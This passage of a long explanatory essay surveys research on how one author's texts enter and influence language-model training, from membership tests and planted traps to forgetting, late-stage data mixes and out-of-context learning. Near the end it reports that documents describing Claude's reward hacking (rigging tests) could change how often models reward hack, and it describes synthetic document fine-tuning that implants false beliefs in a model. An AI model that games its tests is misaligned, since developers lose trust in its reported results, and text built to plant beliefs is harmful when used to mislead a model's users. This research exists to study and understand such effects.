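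Zhang and colleagues argue that no choice of control texts can fully solve this for a closed model. The false-positive rate depends on how the model would have scored this text if the developer had left it out of training, and an outsider can't retrain the model to find out. Scores on other texts don't settle this either. For example, half of all possible models might give an unusual text a very low loss without having trained on it. The test would then be wrong about that text half the time, even if it gave no false alarms on a thousand others.

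### Pooling many texts

Maini, Jia and colleagues proposed testing a whole collection of texts at once in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). A writer gives their published work and some comparable unpublished work to a trusted arbiter, who has access to the model's probabilities and checks whether the published texts score better on average. This can work where tests on single texts fail, because random differences between texts partly cancel out in the average. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, while the average effect of training stays the same.

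The gain is large. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 of their matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% significance level. Reaching the same chance took 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published checkpoint from just before midtraining. The author in the running example has a thousand posts, so the published half of each pair is easy to supply, but matching unpublished posts are hard to find.

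An author's earlier drafts are the obvious texts to compare with the published version, but they are usually less polished. Zhang and colleagues raise a second objection, using *Harry Potter* as an example. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have picked Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still assign the published text a higher probability than a copy with the other name, because other people have written so much about Harry Potter. That difference would be an effect of the book's publication, but the test would treat it as evidence that the model was trained on the book.

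Access is also a problem, since users of commercial chatbots typically can't see token probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) offers a method that doesn't need them, but it fails if the developer used fewer than half of the texts. If crawlers collect 80% of the example author's blog posts and 60% of those survive the filters, only 48% reach the pool, which is just too few for this method.

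### Marks placed before publication

Meeus and colleagues tested whether planted text could reveal that a model had been trained on a book, much as mapmakers used to add a fictitious street to recognise stolen maps. They used CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens. They generated meaningless passages, inserted each into a different book between one and 1,000 times, and kept similar passages out of training as controls. The table gives the AUC of their best test, which compares CroissantLLM's loss with a reference model's.

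| Length of trap | Inserted once | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Training went through each book twice, so the number of readings is double what the table shows. Even the best result is far from certain, and it required adding 100,000 tokens of nonsense to books that originally averaged 98,000 tokens. Four to eight readings were enough in the OLMo 2 experiment, probably because those texts were whole papers, the readings came late in training and the reference model was almost identical.

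A website can hide traps in a page's code, where human readers won't see them, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a crawler picks them up. But a page that repeats one passage a thousand times would probably fail Dolma 3's rules against repetition. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly, to get past deduplication, though it acknowledges that a developer who looks for traps could still remove them.

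A watermark spreads a signal across the whole text. A secret key randomly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a language model writes or rewrites the text with a slight preference for green words. A model trained on enough of this text learns the same preference. Zhang and colleagues say the preference is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. But 5% is 2.5 million times the share that the blog in the running example supplies at average weight, and the author would have to let a model write or rewrite their posts.

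### One sentence published and 999 withheld

A mark makes a sound test if the author picks it at random, because the probability of a coincidence is then known in advance. For example, the author could write a sentence with three blanks and list ten equally suitable words for each, which gives 1,000 possible sentences. The author draws one with a random number generator, publishes it at the foot of a post, and keeps the other 999 private, leaving a dated copy of the list with someone trustworthy. When a new model comes out, the author measures its loss on all 1,000 sentences and ranks them from lowest to highest.

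If the model has learned nothing from the published sentence, the draw can't have affected the ranking, and that sentence is equally likely to be in any position. So

p = rank ÷ 1,000.

With 1,000 candidates, ranking first gives p = 0.001, ranking tenth gives 0.01 and ranking fiftieth gives 0.05. The draw was no more likely to pick natural-sounding sentences, so differences in how natural the candidates sound don't bias the test. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, with N equally likely candidates, a test that accepts any rank up to k has a false-positive rate of at most k/N.

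The sentence must be dull enough that nobody repeats it, or the Harry Potter problem returns. The author should also choose the threshold and the list of models before testing. Someone who tests 20 unrelated models and accepts any rank in the top 50 has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) also compares planted phrases with controls, and claims exact control of false positives. Its formula assumes that planted and control phrases would score alike without training, which a random draw ensures but careful matching does not.

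A sentence that the model read once probably won't come first. An AUC of 0.55, as in the table for a 100-token trap inserted once, would put the published mark at about 450th place on average, hardly better than the 500th expected by chance. The author could place a different random mark in each of many posts and average the ranks. A single rank has a standard deviation of about 289 under chance, so an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% level takes about

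(2.49 × 289 ÷ 50)² ≈ 207 posts.

If only half of the marked posts reached the model, the average shift would be 25 places instead of 50, and the author would need about 830 posts, which is most of the example author's blog. The starting figure is also uncertain, because the plain loss test scored 0.482 on the same traps. A developer who rephrases web pages would also erase most marks, since Graf and colleagues found that random strings almost never survive a paraphrase.

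### From presence to influence

An author whose mark comes first has good evidence that the developer trained the model on the post, but no evidence that the post's argument affects the model's answers. A text can leave a detectable trace and still have no visible effect. Hayes and colleagues calculated how many attempts it would take to make the model reproduce the texts that their test had correctly identified. Even the easiest text would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

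A model can reproduce a text almost perfectly without adopting its views. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more than 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that doesn't show whether the model's answers reflect Orwell's politics. A model can also answer detailed questions about Harry Potter without having been trained on the novels, so even if all of these tests come back negative, an author may still have influenced the model through other people's writing. Finding out whether a post changed a model's answers requires measuring the post's counterfactual effect, or estimating it with influence functions, which are formulas that avoid the need to retrain the model.

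## How many documents and wordings a model needs to learn something

A model can recite a sentence from its training data and still fail to answer a question about it. Researchers usually study this gap with invented people, because a model can't have read about them anywhere else. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models on the biographies until the models could complete almost any sentence in them. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested the models on questions about the other half.

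| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

A model with 682 million weights could not answer the questions even after training on each single biography 1,350 times.

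To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When each person had one biography, the classifier could hardly predict the employer until the word just before it, where its accuracy reached nearly 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from the birth date, university and other details that always came first, which are missing from a question that gives only the person's name. After training on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifier could predict nearly all six facts before the model had read any of them, so the model had linked them to the name itself.

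Models trained on the web should do better than the 9.7% suggests, because the web contains many questions and answers and many descriptions of well-known people. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect of both. When they mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even though each person had only one biography. Giving some people many varied biographies also improved the answers about people who had only one. A little-known author therefore benefits from what a model has learned from other text.

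Even so, repetition has limits in much larger models. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching new facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. After training on one repeated statement, the models could recall a fact but were worse at applying it, combining it with other facts or reasoning about what would follow if it were different. Their answers were often only approximately right, and lenient marking raised their scores by 26 to 28 percentage points. More repetition did not consistently help. Varied prompts cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, even though none of them showed the fact being applied. An author who coins a concept wants models to apply it, so this result is more relevant than the one about birthdays.

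### Facts learned in one direction

The order of a sentence also matters. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their experiment, which used sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description, the fine-tuned model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name.

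*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) says that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. Part of the cause is the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained with a different objective from Llama's, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%.

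Writers usually define a term by putting it first, as in "Glue work is the coordination that holds a team together." A model trained on that sentence may learn to explain glue work when asked about it. To bring up the term unasked, the model has to produce the name from a description of the situation. An author who wants this should probably also write sentences that describe the situation first and name it afterwards. This advice is an inference, since the experiments used names and descriptions of people, not coined concepts.

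### How many readings a fact needs

The first large study of this question, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), took trivia questions and counted the documents in training corpora that mentioned both the subject and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, it counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

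To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a model with 4.8 billion weights. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had few, because the original model already answered those poorly.

These counts overstate how often each fact appeared in the models' training data. When Kandpal and colleagues examined 300 of the matched documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Researchers can get exact counts by inserting invented facts into training data. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) did this with models with 360 million weights. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

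In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found that fewer exposures could be enough. They mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into educational web pages, with between one and 256 exposures per person, and trained models with about 40 million weights. The models rarely learned facts after eight or fewer exposures. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. Lu and Zhang spread the exposures evenly over training and tested the models at the end, so these figures allow for some forgetting.

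Models trained in a 4-bit number format, which makes training cheaper, needed about 1.5 times as many readings to reach the same recall. Their loss on ordinary web text was only 2% higher, so a developer who looked only at the loss would hardly notice the effect on recall.

*FictionalQA* (2025) reviews earlier work and finds consistent evidence that larger models memorise more of their training data, and after fewer repetitions. Models also seem to memorise faster with practice. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), they needed fewer readings to memorise sequences that came up later in training, and the largest, with 57 million weights, memorised some after a single reading. But that experiment tested only memorisation, and Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies show that a model can memorise a sequence without being able to use the information in it.

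### Competition for a model's capacity

A model stores what it learns in a limited number of weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store per weight. A birth date chosen at random from 67,200 possibilities contains log₂(67,200) ≈ 16 bits of information. Their models stored about two bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit after seeing it 100 times. At two bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight.

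A model has plenty of room for one author's facts. Ten thousand facts of 16 bits each would take up 80,000 weights at two bits per weight, about a thousandth of one per cent of a 7-billion-weight model. Capacity therefore matters less than whether training stores the facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful token, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge at 100 exposures per fact, but only 1.3 times less at 1,000. Starting each useful text with a special marker, similar to a website's domain name, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. An author can't count on this, because the developer decides whether the training text includes a page's address.

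A model can go suddenly from learning almost none of the facts in a set of documents to learning most of them once the documents' share of the training data passes a threshold. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* describes mixing synthetic biographies with web text in different proportions. A model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people when their biographies made up 30% of its training data, but learned 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Below the threshold, longer training hardly helped. A model with 70 million weights, trained on a mix with 20% biographies, had still learned almost nothing from them after training on each one about 3,000 times.

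The paper compares this to packing a knapsack. Training reduces the average prediction error, so a model with limited capacity uses it for whatever reduces that error most. If a fact comes up too rarely, the model gains more by learning general patterns in web text. A larger model has room for both, so the frequency a fact needs falls as the number of weights, M, rises. In the experiments,

threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ M^1.152,

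which means that a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. Published models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families follow a similar pattern: the larger ones can answer questions about less popular subjects.

If one author's whole output had to reach a threshold like 30% or 40%, there would be no hope. But the threshold depends on how often each fact appears, whoever wrote it. At 40%, each biography's share of the training text was

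0.4 ÷ 1.28 million ≈ 31 parts in 100 million.

That is still more than three times the share of everything the author in the running example has written. The formula gives rough estimates for larger models trained on 15 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 180,000 tokens about each person, or 1,800 readings of a 100-token biography. A model with 400 billion weights would need only about 1,700 tokens, or 17 readings. At average weight, a model would read 350,000 tokens from the author's blog during training. If the blog contained only such biographies, the smaller model would learn roughly two of them and the larger one roughly 200.

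These numbers come from extending a trend to a model a thousand times larger than the one they start from, so they could be very wrong. They still show why no single number of documents is enough for every model. The paper also warns that real sources contain many kinds of knowledge, some easier to learn than others, so the jumps may be less obvious outside experiments.

An author should probably write about fewer ideas and return to them more often. The same experiments support this for collections of facts. When the researchers discarded half of a set of Wikipedia biographies but kept the set's share of the training data at 10%, the model learned four times as many facts in total. Adding short entries with just a name, birth date and occupation increased the number of facts learned up to 20-fold. By analogy, an author could briefly state an important idea wherever it comes up.

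### Turning 1.3 million tokens into 455 million

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used a collection the same size as the running author's, with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. They wanted to teach its contents to Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion weights. The model initially answered 39.49% of four-choice questions about the texts correctly, where guessing would average 25%. Further training on the texts themselves lowered its score.

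They then used a method called EntiGraph, in which GPT-4 lists the people, places and concepts in a text, then writes about how each pair or group of three is related in that text. This connects points that the original may have made in separate places. The method produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every token in the original collection. After training on them, Llama answered 56.22% of the questions correctly. The original model scored 60.35% when it could look up relevant passages, so training on EntiGraph's text gave 80% of the improvement that retrieval did.

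Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rephrase the texts repeatedly, but this improved the score much more slowly. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports a similar ranking when the amount of text is held constant. Repetition helped, paraphrases helped more, and "auxiliary views", which present the same knowledge from complementary angles, helped most. The benefit of paraphrasing shrank when the model processed more text between weight updates.

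Varied wording may also slow learning at first. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), models that read facts in many sentence patterns were less accurate early in training than models that read fewer patterns, and overtook them only later. If a model will read a fact just a few times, consistent wording might work better.

### One essay or 100 pages

Suppose an author coins the term "paper owner" for somebody who is officially responsible for a piece of software but has never worked on it. In one case, the author explains it in a single essay and nobody takes it up. In the other, several writers explain it in their own words on 100 different pages. If 48% of the pages reach the data pool, as in the earlier estimate for a personal blog, the averages are:

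| | One essay | 100 pages by several writers |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the pool | 0.48 | 48 |
| Readings at average weight (0.55 passes) | 0.26 | 26 |
| Readings if every page in the pool gets seven passes | 3.4 | 336 |

The essay has a slightly less than even chance of reaching the pool. If it does, and scores in the top 5% for its topic, the model trains on the same wording seven times. Lu and Zhang's small models rarely learned a fact from so few exposures, though a much larger model might. Even at average weight, the 100 pages provide 26 exposures, with far more varied wording. That is within the range where the small models learned many facts.

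A coined term is harder to test than a birth date because a model may be able to guess its meaning. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) identifies 37 concepts that larger models could apply given only the name, while smaller models needed explanatory text. Models can also answer factual questions correctly when the subject and answer never appeared together in training. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that attributes this to guessing likely answers and knowing related facts. A sensible explanation of "paper owner" would therefore be weak evidence that the model had learned the term from anyone. The author should ask about a part of the definition that can't be guessed from the words, such as the condition that the person has never worked on the software.

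The author could also write all 100 pages alone. If they were copies of the original essay, deduplication would leave only one. If the author reworded each page, the model would be expected to read the pages as many times as if several people had written them, so any advantage of having several writers would have to come from what the others added. The experiments give good evidence that different wordings, orders and connections make knowledge easier to use. That other people would supply more of these than the author is an inference. They might describe a problem at their own company before introducing the term, so that the model also sees the two in reverse order. They might also apply the term to hospital equipment, or argue that paper owners are sometimes useful.

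None of these experiments compares many human writers with one who varies their work on purpose. GPT-4 wrote all 455 million tokens in EntiGraph, which suggests that one careful writer could do well. A developer that rephrases web pages might add some variety to a single essay's wording, though repeated rephrasing worked poorly for Yang and colleagues. Other writers may also change the idea as they spread it. If most of them use "paper owner" for any absent manager, the model will probably learn that meaning instead of the author's.

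## When in training a text is read: forgetting and late-stage data

An author's influence on a model depends partly on the order of the training data, so two texts that appear equally often can have very different effects. Later training partly overwrites what the model learned from earlier text, the learning rate usually falls as training goes on, and many developers save their best data for the end.

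### How quickly a model forgets a fact

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed the process step by step. They had GPT-4 write 120 descriptions of things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed training OLMo 7B, an early open model from the Allen Institute, and added the descriptions to its original data. In each training step, a model processes one batch of text, here about 4 million tokens, and then its weights are updated. Some descriptions appeared in only one batch. Others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or reworded each time.

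After each exposure, the probability that the model gave to the right words jumped, then began to fall. With repeated exposures, the gains built up faster than the model lost them. Chang and colleagues measured retention, R, as the share of the total improvement in log probability that was left t steps after the last peak. It fell in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ ÷ t₁).

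For reworded descriptions in a half-trained model, a was 0.21 on the sentences of the original text. The model therefore lost about 21% of the improvement between steps 10 and 100, and another 21% between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting under this power law is fast at first and then slows.

Word-for-word repetition caused bigger initial improvements than rewording, but the model also forgot the repeated text faster, and after 2,000 steps the remaining improvements were about equal. Batch size made more difference. Chang and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that, with normal batches and reworded text, the improvement would disappear after 90 to 760 billion tokens of further training, depending on the kind of question, but after only 2 to 3 billion with batches a sixteenth of the size.

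If a fact comes up less often than this, the model loses each gain before the next one and may never learn the fact, however long training lasts. The 100 pages about "paper owner" gave the model 26 readings in a run of 15 trillion tokens, or one every 580 billion. By most of these estimates, that is too few. But the experiment followed the model for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so the estimates extrapolate the trend at least 14-fold. Chang and colleagues also expect the real limit to depend on how many related facts the model reads. OLMo 7B gained more from each exposure than a model with a billion weights, so the largest models may need fewer readings.

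*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), an earlier paper by Jagielski and colleagues, defines an example as forgotten if, a given number of steps after the model last trained on it, a privacy attack such as membership inference succeeds no more often than a chosen rate. To test language models, the researchers added a batch of 4,096 random strings, with up to 100 copies of each. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), the researchers found that image, speech and language models all forget examples over time.

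An author's random mark is therefore harder to detect if the model was trained on it early. The model may retain a fact from the same post for longer, because other people's pages can repeat the fact but not the mark.

### Why the very end is a poor place too

A model has the least time to forget a text it reads just before training stops, but the learning rate is then usually close to zero, so the text hardly changes the model's parameters. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, describe the learning rate as a hidden weight on every piece of training text.

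Developers lower the learning rate because every batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, and at a high rate the weights keep overshooting. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) borrows the picture of a river valley. At a high rate, the model moves along the river but stays up on the slopes. When the rate falls, the model sinks towards the water and its loss drops quickly. A cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually throughout training, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule raises it briefly, holds it level, and lowers it only in the last part.

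Luo and colleagues tested how this affects good data. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted so that the text with the highest quality scores came last. As an alternative to lowering the learning rate, they kept it constant and averaged the last six saved copies of the weights, which also smooths out the overshooting. The table gives average benchmark scores.

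| Order of the text | Rate falls at the end | Rate stays constant, weights averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 50.56 | 49.94 |
| Best text last | 50.34 | 50.95 |

Saving the best text for last helped only when the learning rate stayed high. The differences are about a point or less, so a low rate probably does waste some of that text's benefit, but only a modest amount. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Adding extra curated data in the last 10% of training slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule, but under warmup-stable-decay it produced the best result of the four combinations tested. That model was presumably trained on more curated text in total, whereas Luo and colleagues only changed the order.

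Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, worked out where the balance lies. Besides changing the weights in response to text, most training programs shrink them slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. The contribution of step i to the final weights is then

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × the product of (1 − ηⱼλ) over all later steps j,

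where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. The first part is large when the learning rate is high. The second is large when few steps remain to shrink the contribution. A text does best when neither is small.

To check this, Bergsma and colleagues measured the finished model's loss on each batch it had trained on, in the original order. They also trained a series of models with 610 million weights, putting the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text into a different tenth of the training each time. The text helped most when placed where the finished model's loss on its old batches was lowest. When the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of training, the best place was before the drop. When the rate fell steadily to zero, retention was best shortly before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports the same pattern and adds that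 models trained at a constant rate strongly overfit to the last text they were trained on.

Bergsma and colleagues use this to explain a puzzle about Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Meta tried using practice questions for mathematics benchmarks as the last training data. This greatly improved the model with 8 billion weights, but not the one with 405 billion. The larger model's final phase lasted only 40 million tokens, or about three steps, while its already tiny learning rate fell to zero. The model could hardly have learned much in that phase, though it may also have had less left to learn.

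Developers may stop lowering the learning rate during pretraining. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that models with 1 and 8 billion weights did better after training on example answers if their developers had never lowered the rate in pretraining. If big developers adopt that approach, the last text a model reads in pretraining will influence it more.

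### What developers put in the late mix

Most openly documented models now have some kind of late mix, but its size and contents vary widely. The table lists models from earlier sections, plus the small model for European languages described in *MiniLingua* (2025).

| Model | Late phase | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 100 billion tokens, after up to 5.9 trillion | Data for mathematics, code and reasoning, including questions made from Reddit and Wikipedia |
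| OLMo 2 13B | Last 5.7% of training | A high-quality blend |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Last 6% of pretraining | Mainly high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Last 25% of pretraining | Mainly high-quality sources |
| MiniLingua | Last 10% of pretraining | 30% high-quality data, 70% ordinary web text |

Bergsma and colleagues call data "high-quality" for a task if using it in place of ordinary data improves performance on that task. In practice, performance again means benchmark scores, so an excellent original essay on friendship might not qualify. Developers may also try several data mixes before choosing one, as *MiniLingua* describes.

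Developers usually choose whole sources or datasets for the late phase of training, so an individual author's work is included mainly if it was written for one of them. A quality classifier may also select single pages. If the Olmo developers had filled their 100 billion tokens entirely with web pages, they could have included only about 1.2% of the web text in Dolma 3's pool. Developers can also use a post as source material for generated questions. Some developers add recent text in the late phase, which should favour new posts over old ones, and researchers have used this phase to insert documents about AI.

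With a mix like MiniLingua's, which is 70% ordinary web text, some posts will also be in the last tenth of training by chance.

### The running author in the late mix

The example author's share of a 100-billion-token late mix is 150 times their share of the 15-trillion-token corpus, but that doesn't make the effect 150 times as large, because a model that goes through either set once reads each post once. The late mix changes how close together the posts are and how much other text follows them. If ten of the author's thousand posts explain the same idea in different words, for example, those ten are spread across 100 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

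| | Main corpus | Late mix |
|---|---|---|
| Author's share | 0.087 parts in a million | 13 parts in a million |
| Author's tokens read | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Average gap between posts on the idea | 1.5 trillion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
| Average amount of text read after a post | 7.5 trillion tokens | 50 billion tokens |

Chang and colleagues' results suggest what this does to retention. In the most fully trained version of OLMo 7B that they tested, a was 0.18 for reworded text, and the improvement would have disappeared after about 1,150 billion tokens. After 50 billion tokens, the share left would be

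0.18 × log₁₀(1,150 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.25.

After 7.5 trillion tokens, nothing would be left of a post's effect. The ten posts would reinforce one another in the late mix but hardly at all in the main corpus, where the gap of 1.5 trillion tokens between them is longer than the model's estimated memory.

The calculation is rough. It uses a forgetting rate measured after ten closely spaced exposures, and it omits the falling learning rate, which makes each gain smaller but also slows forgetting. Training also continues after the late mix. Another 100 billion tokens of long documents, the most used for Olmo 3 at that stage, would reduce the quarter to about a sixth, and post-training follows that. Even so, moving posts into the late mix could plausibly determine whether the model retains anything from them.

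### Early text can move the weights further

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, reached a result that seems to contradict this. They studied 18 versions of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved their weights 154 times during training. They defined a batch's contribution as the amount by which it brought the weights closer to their final values:

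contribution = (distance to final weights before the step)² − (distance after it)².

They then estimated how much of this came from each example. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000, a little over a quarter of the way through, and then declined. Until about step 70,000, about 1% of examples or fewer pulled the weights away from their final values, but near the end 8 to 10% did.

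Literary text was more prominent among the strongest contributions early in training, while text on science and technology became more prominent later. Text that the largest Pythia model predicted poorly contributed more than its share in the middle of training. These patterns were broadly similar across model sizes, though the changes tended to come earlier in larger models.

Part of the late decline follows from the definition. If a model has a single weight that must move 10 units to reach its final value, a step of 1 unit in the right direction cuts the squared distance from 100 to 81, a contribution of 19. When only 1 unit remains, the same step contributes 1. With 0.4 units left, it overshoots and leaves the weight 0.6 units away, so its contribution is negative even though it went in the right direction. This can't explain why contributions were also small at the start, when the weights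 had furthest to go. Those early steps must have been small or in other directions.

How far a model's weights move is also a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Suppose a model's answer is 10x + 0.1y, where x and y are two of its weights. Moving y by 1 changes the answer by 0.1. Moving x by 0.1 changes the answer by 1, so a tenth of the movement has ten times the effect. A model could learn an author's term from a late post through a tiny change to weights that strongly affect its answers, while an early post could move many weights a long way even if the model learned only grammar from it that it would have learned from any other page.

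Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't directly capture changes in behaviour. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no new experiments, makes the same point about their study. It adds that text which helped to form an ability may be of little further use once the model has it. The Pythia models also weren't trained on a mix of data selected for the late stage, so the study can't show what such a mix would have contributed.

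The retention experiments are more relevant to an author who wants a model to remember something specific, because they measure how well the finished model predicts the text. They suggest that a model retains a text best when it reads it late in training, while the learning rate is still high enough to learn from it.

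## How statements in documents turn into behaviour

The retention experiments measured how well a model predicts text it was trained on, but a model can predict a sentence perfectly without the sentence ever affecting its behaviour. An author who gives advice, or describes how an AI system ought to behave, needs the text to influence the model's responses in conversations where nobody mentions it. Researchers call this out-of-context learning, because the text appeared in training but isn't in the model's context (the prompt).

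### The chatbot that answers in German

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. Pangolin answers in German, for example, while Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, but included no examples of any of the seven answering a question. Then they gave the model a chatbot's name and a question. To answer as Pangolin, the model had to:

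1. connect the name in the prompt with the descriptions from training;
2. recall from them that Pangolin answers in German;
3. answer the question in German instead of reciting the description.

The model also had to do this without first writing out any reasoning. Training had rewarded it only for predicting the descriptions, so it had no practice at the last step.

The result depended on varying the wording of the descriptions. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 behaved correctly at most 6% of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots. The untrained model scored 2%, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the marking. With 300 paraphrases instead of copies, accuracy rose to 17%. Examples of three other chatbots' behaviour didn't help on their own, but combined with the paraphrases they raised the average to 37% with one version of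 the prompt.

That average covers large differences between chatbots. With this prompt, GPT-3 gave the right calling code as Aardvark 60% of the time, but scored zero as Pangolin, which was supposed to answer in German. It did better at German in a harder test, where the prompt named only Pangolin's maker, a fictitious company called Latent AI, and the model had to combine two descriptions. With one wording of that prompt, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German, although no model averaged more than 9% across all seven chatbots. A small change to the prompt can therefore determine whether a model acts on statements in its training documents.

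Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but they improved less at acting on them. An author who wants to know whether their advice affects a model's behaviour therefore has to set a task where the advice applies, because asking the model to state the advice only tests recall.

### Conclusions that no single document contains

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and hidden cities with labels such as "City 50337". No document stated which city a label referred to, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model couldn't simply name a near neighbour. After training on 5,045 examples for each of five hidden cities, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris. It also answered questions about the hidden cities' countries and food more accurately than guessing would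 explain.

When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, which suggests it had made the inference during training. A model might similarly learn an attitude that runs through an author's posts even if no post states it. But the city's identity explained all 5,045 of its examples, whereas an author's posts have many other things in common. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex patterns.

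Descriptions of a model's behaviour may affect that behaviour too. One example is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, such as by rigging the tests that check a program. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, described in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used training documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but didn't demonstrate it. Training on such documents could make reward hacking either more or less common. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. If the result holds up, public articles about what AI models do could influence later models without including any examples of the behaviour.

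### Synthetic documents and the depth of a belief

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers generate many documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, then train a model further on them. Nothing else in a model's training data contradicts the claim that Pangolin answers in German, but this method can also implant claims that the model's earlier training does contradict.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) adapted the method from earlier work at Anthropic and used it to implant 24 claims, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised examples of each.

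This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the trained model was too likely to mention the claim when answering unrelated questions.

They considered a belief deep if it passed three kinds of test:

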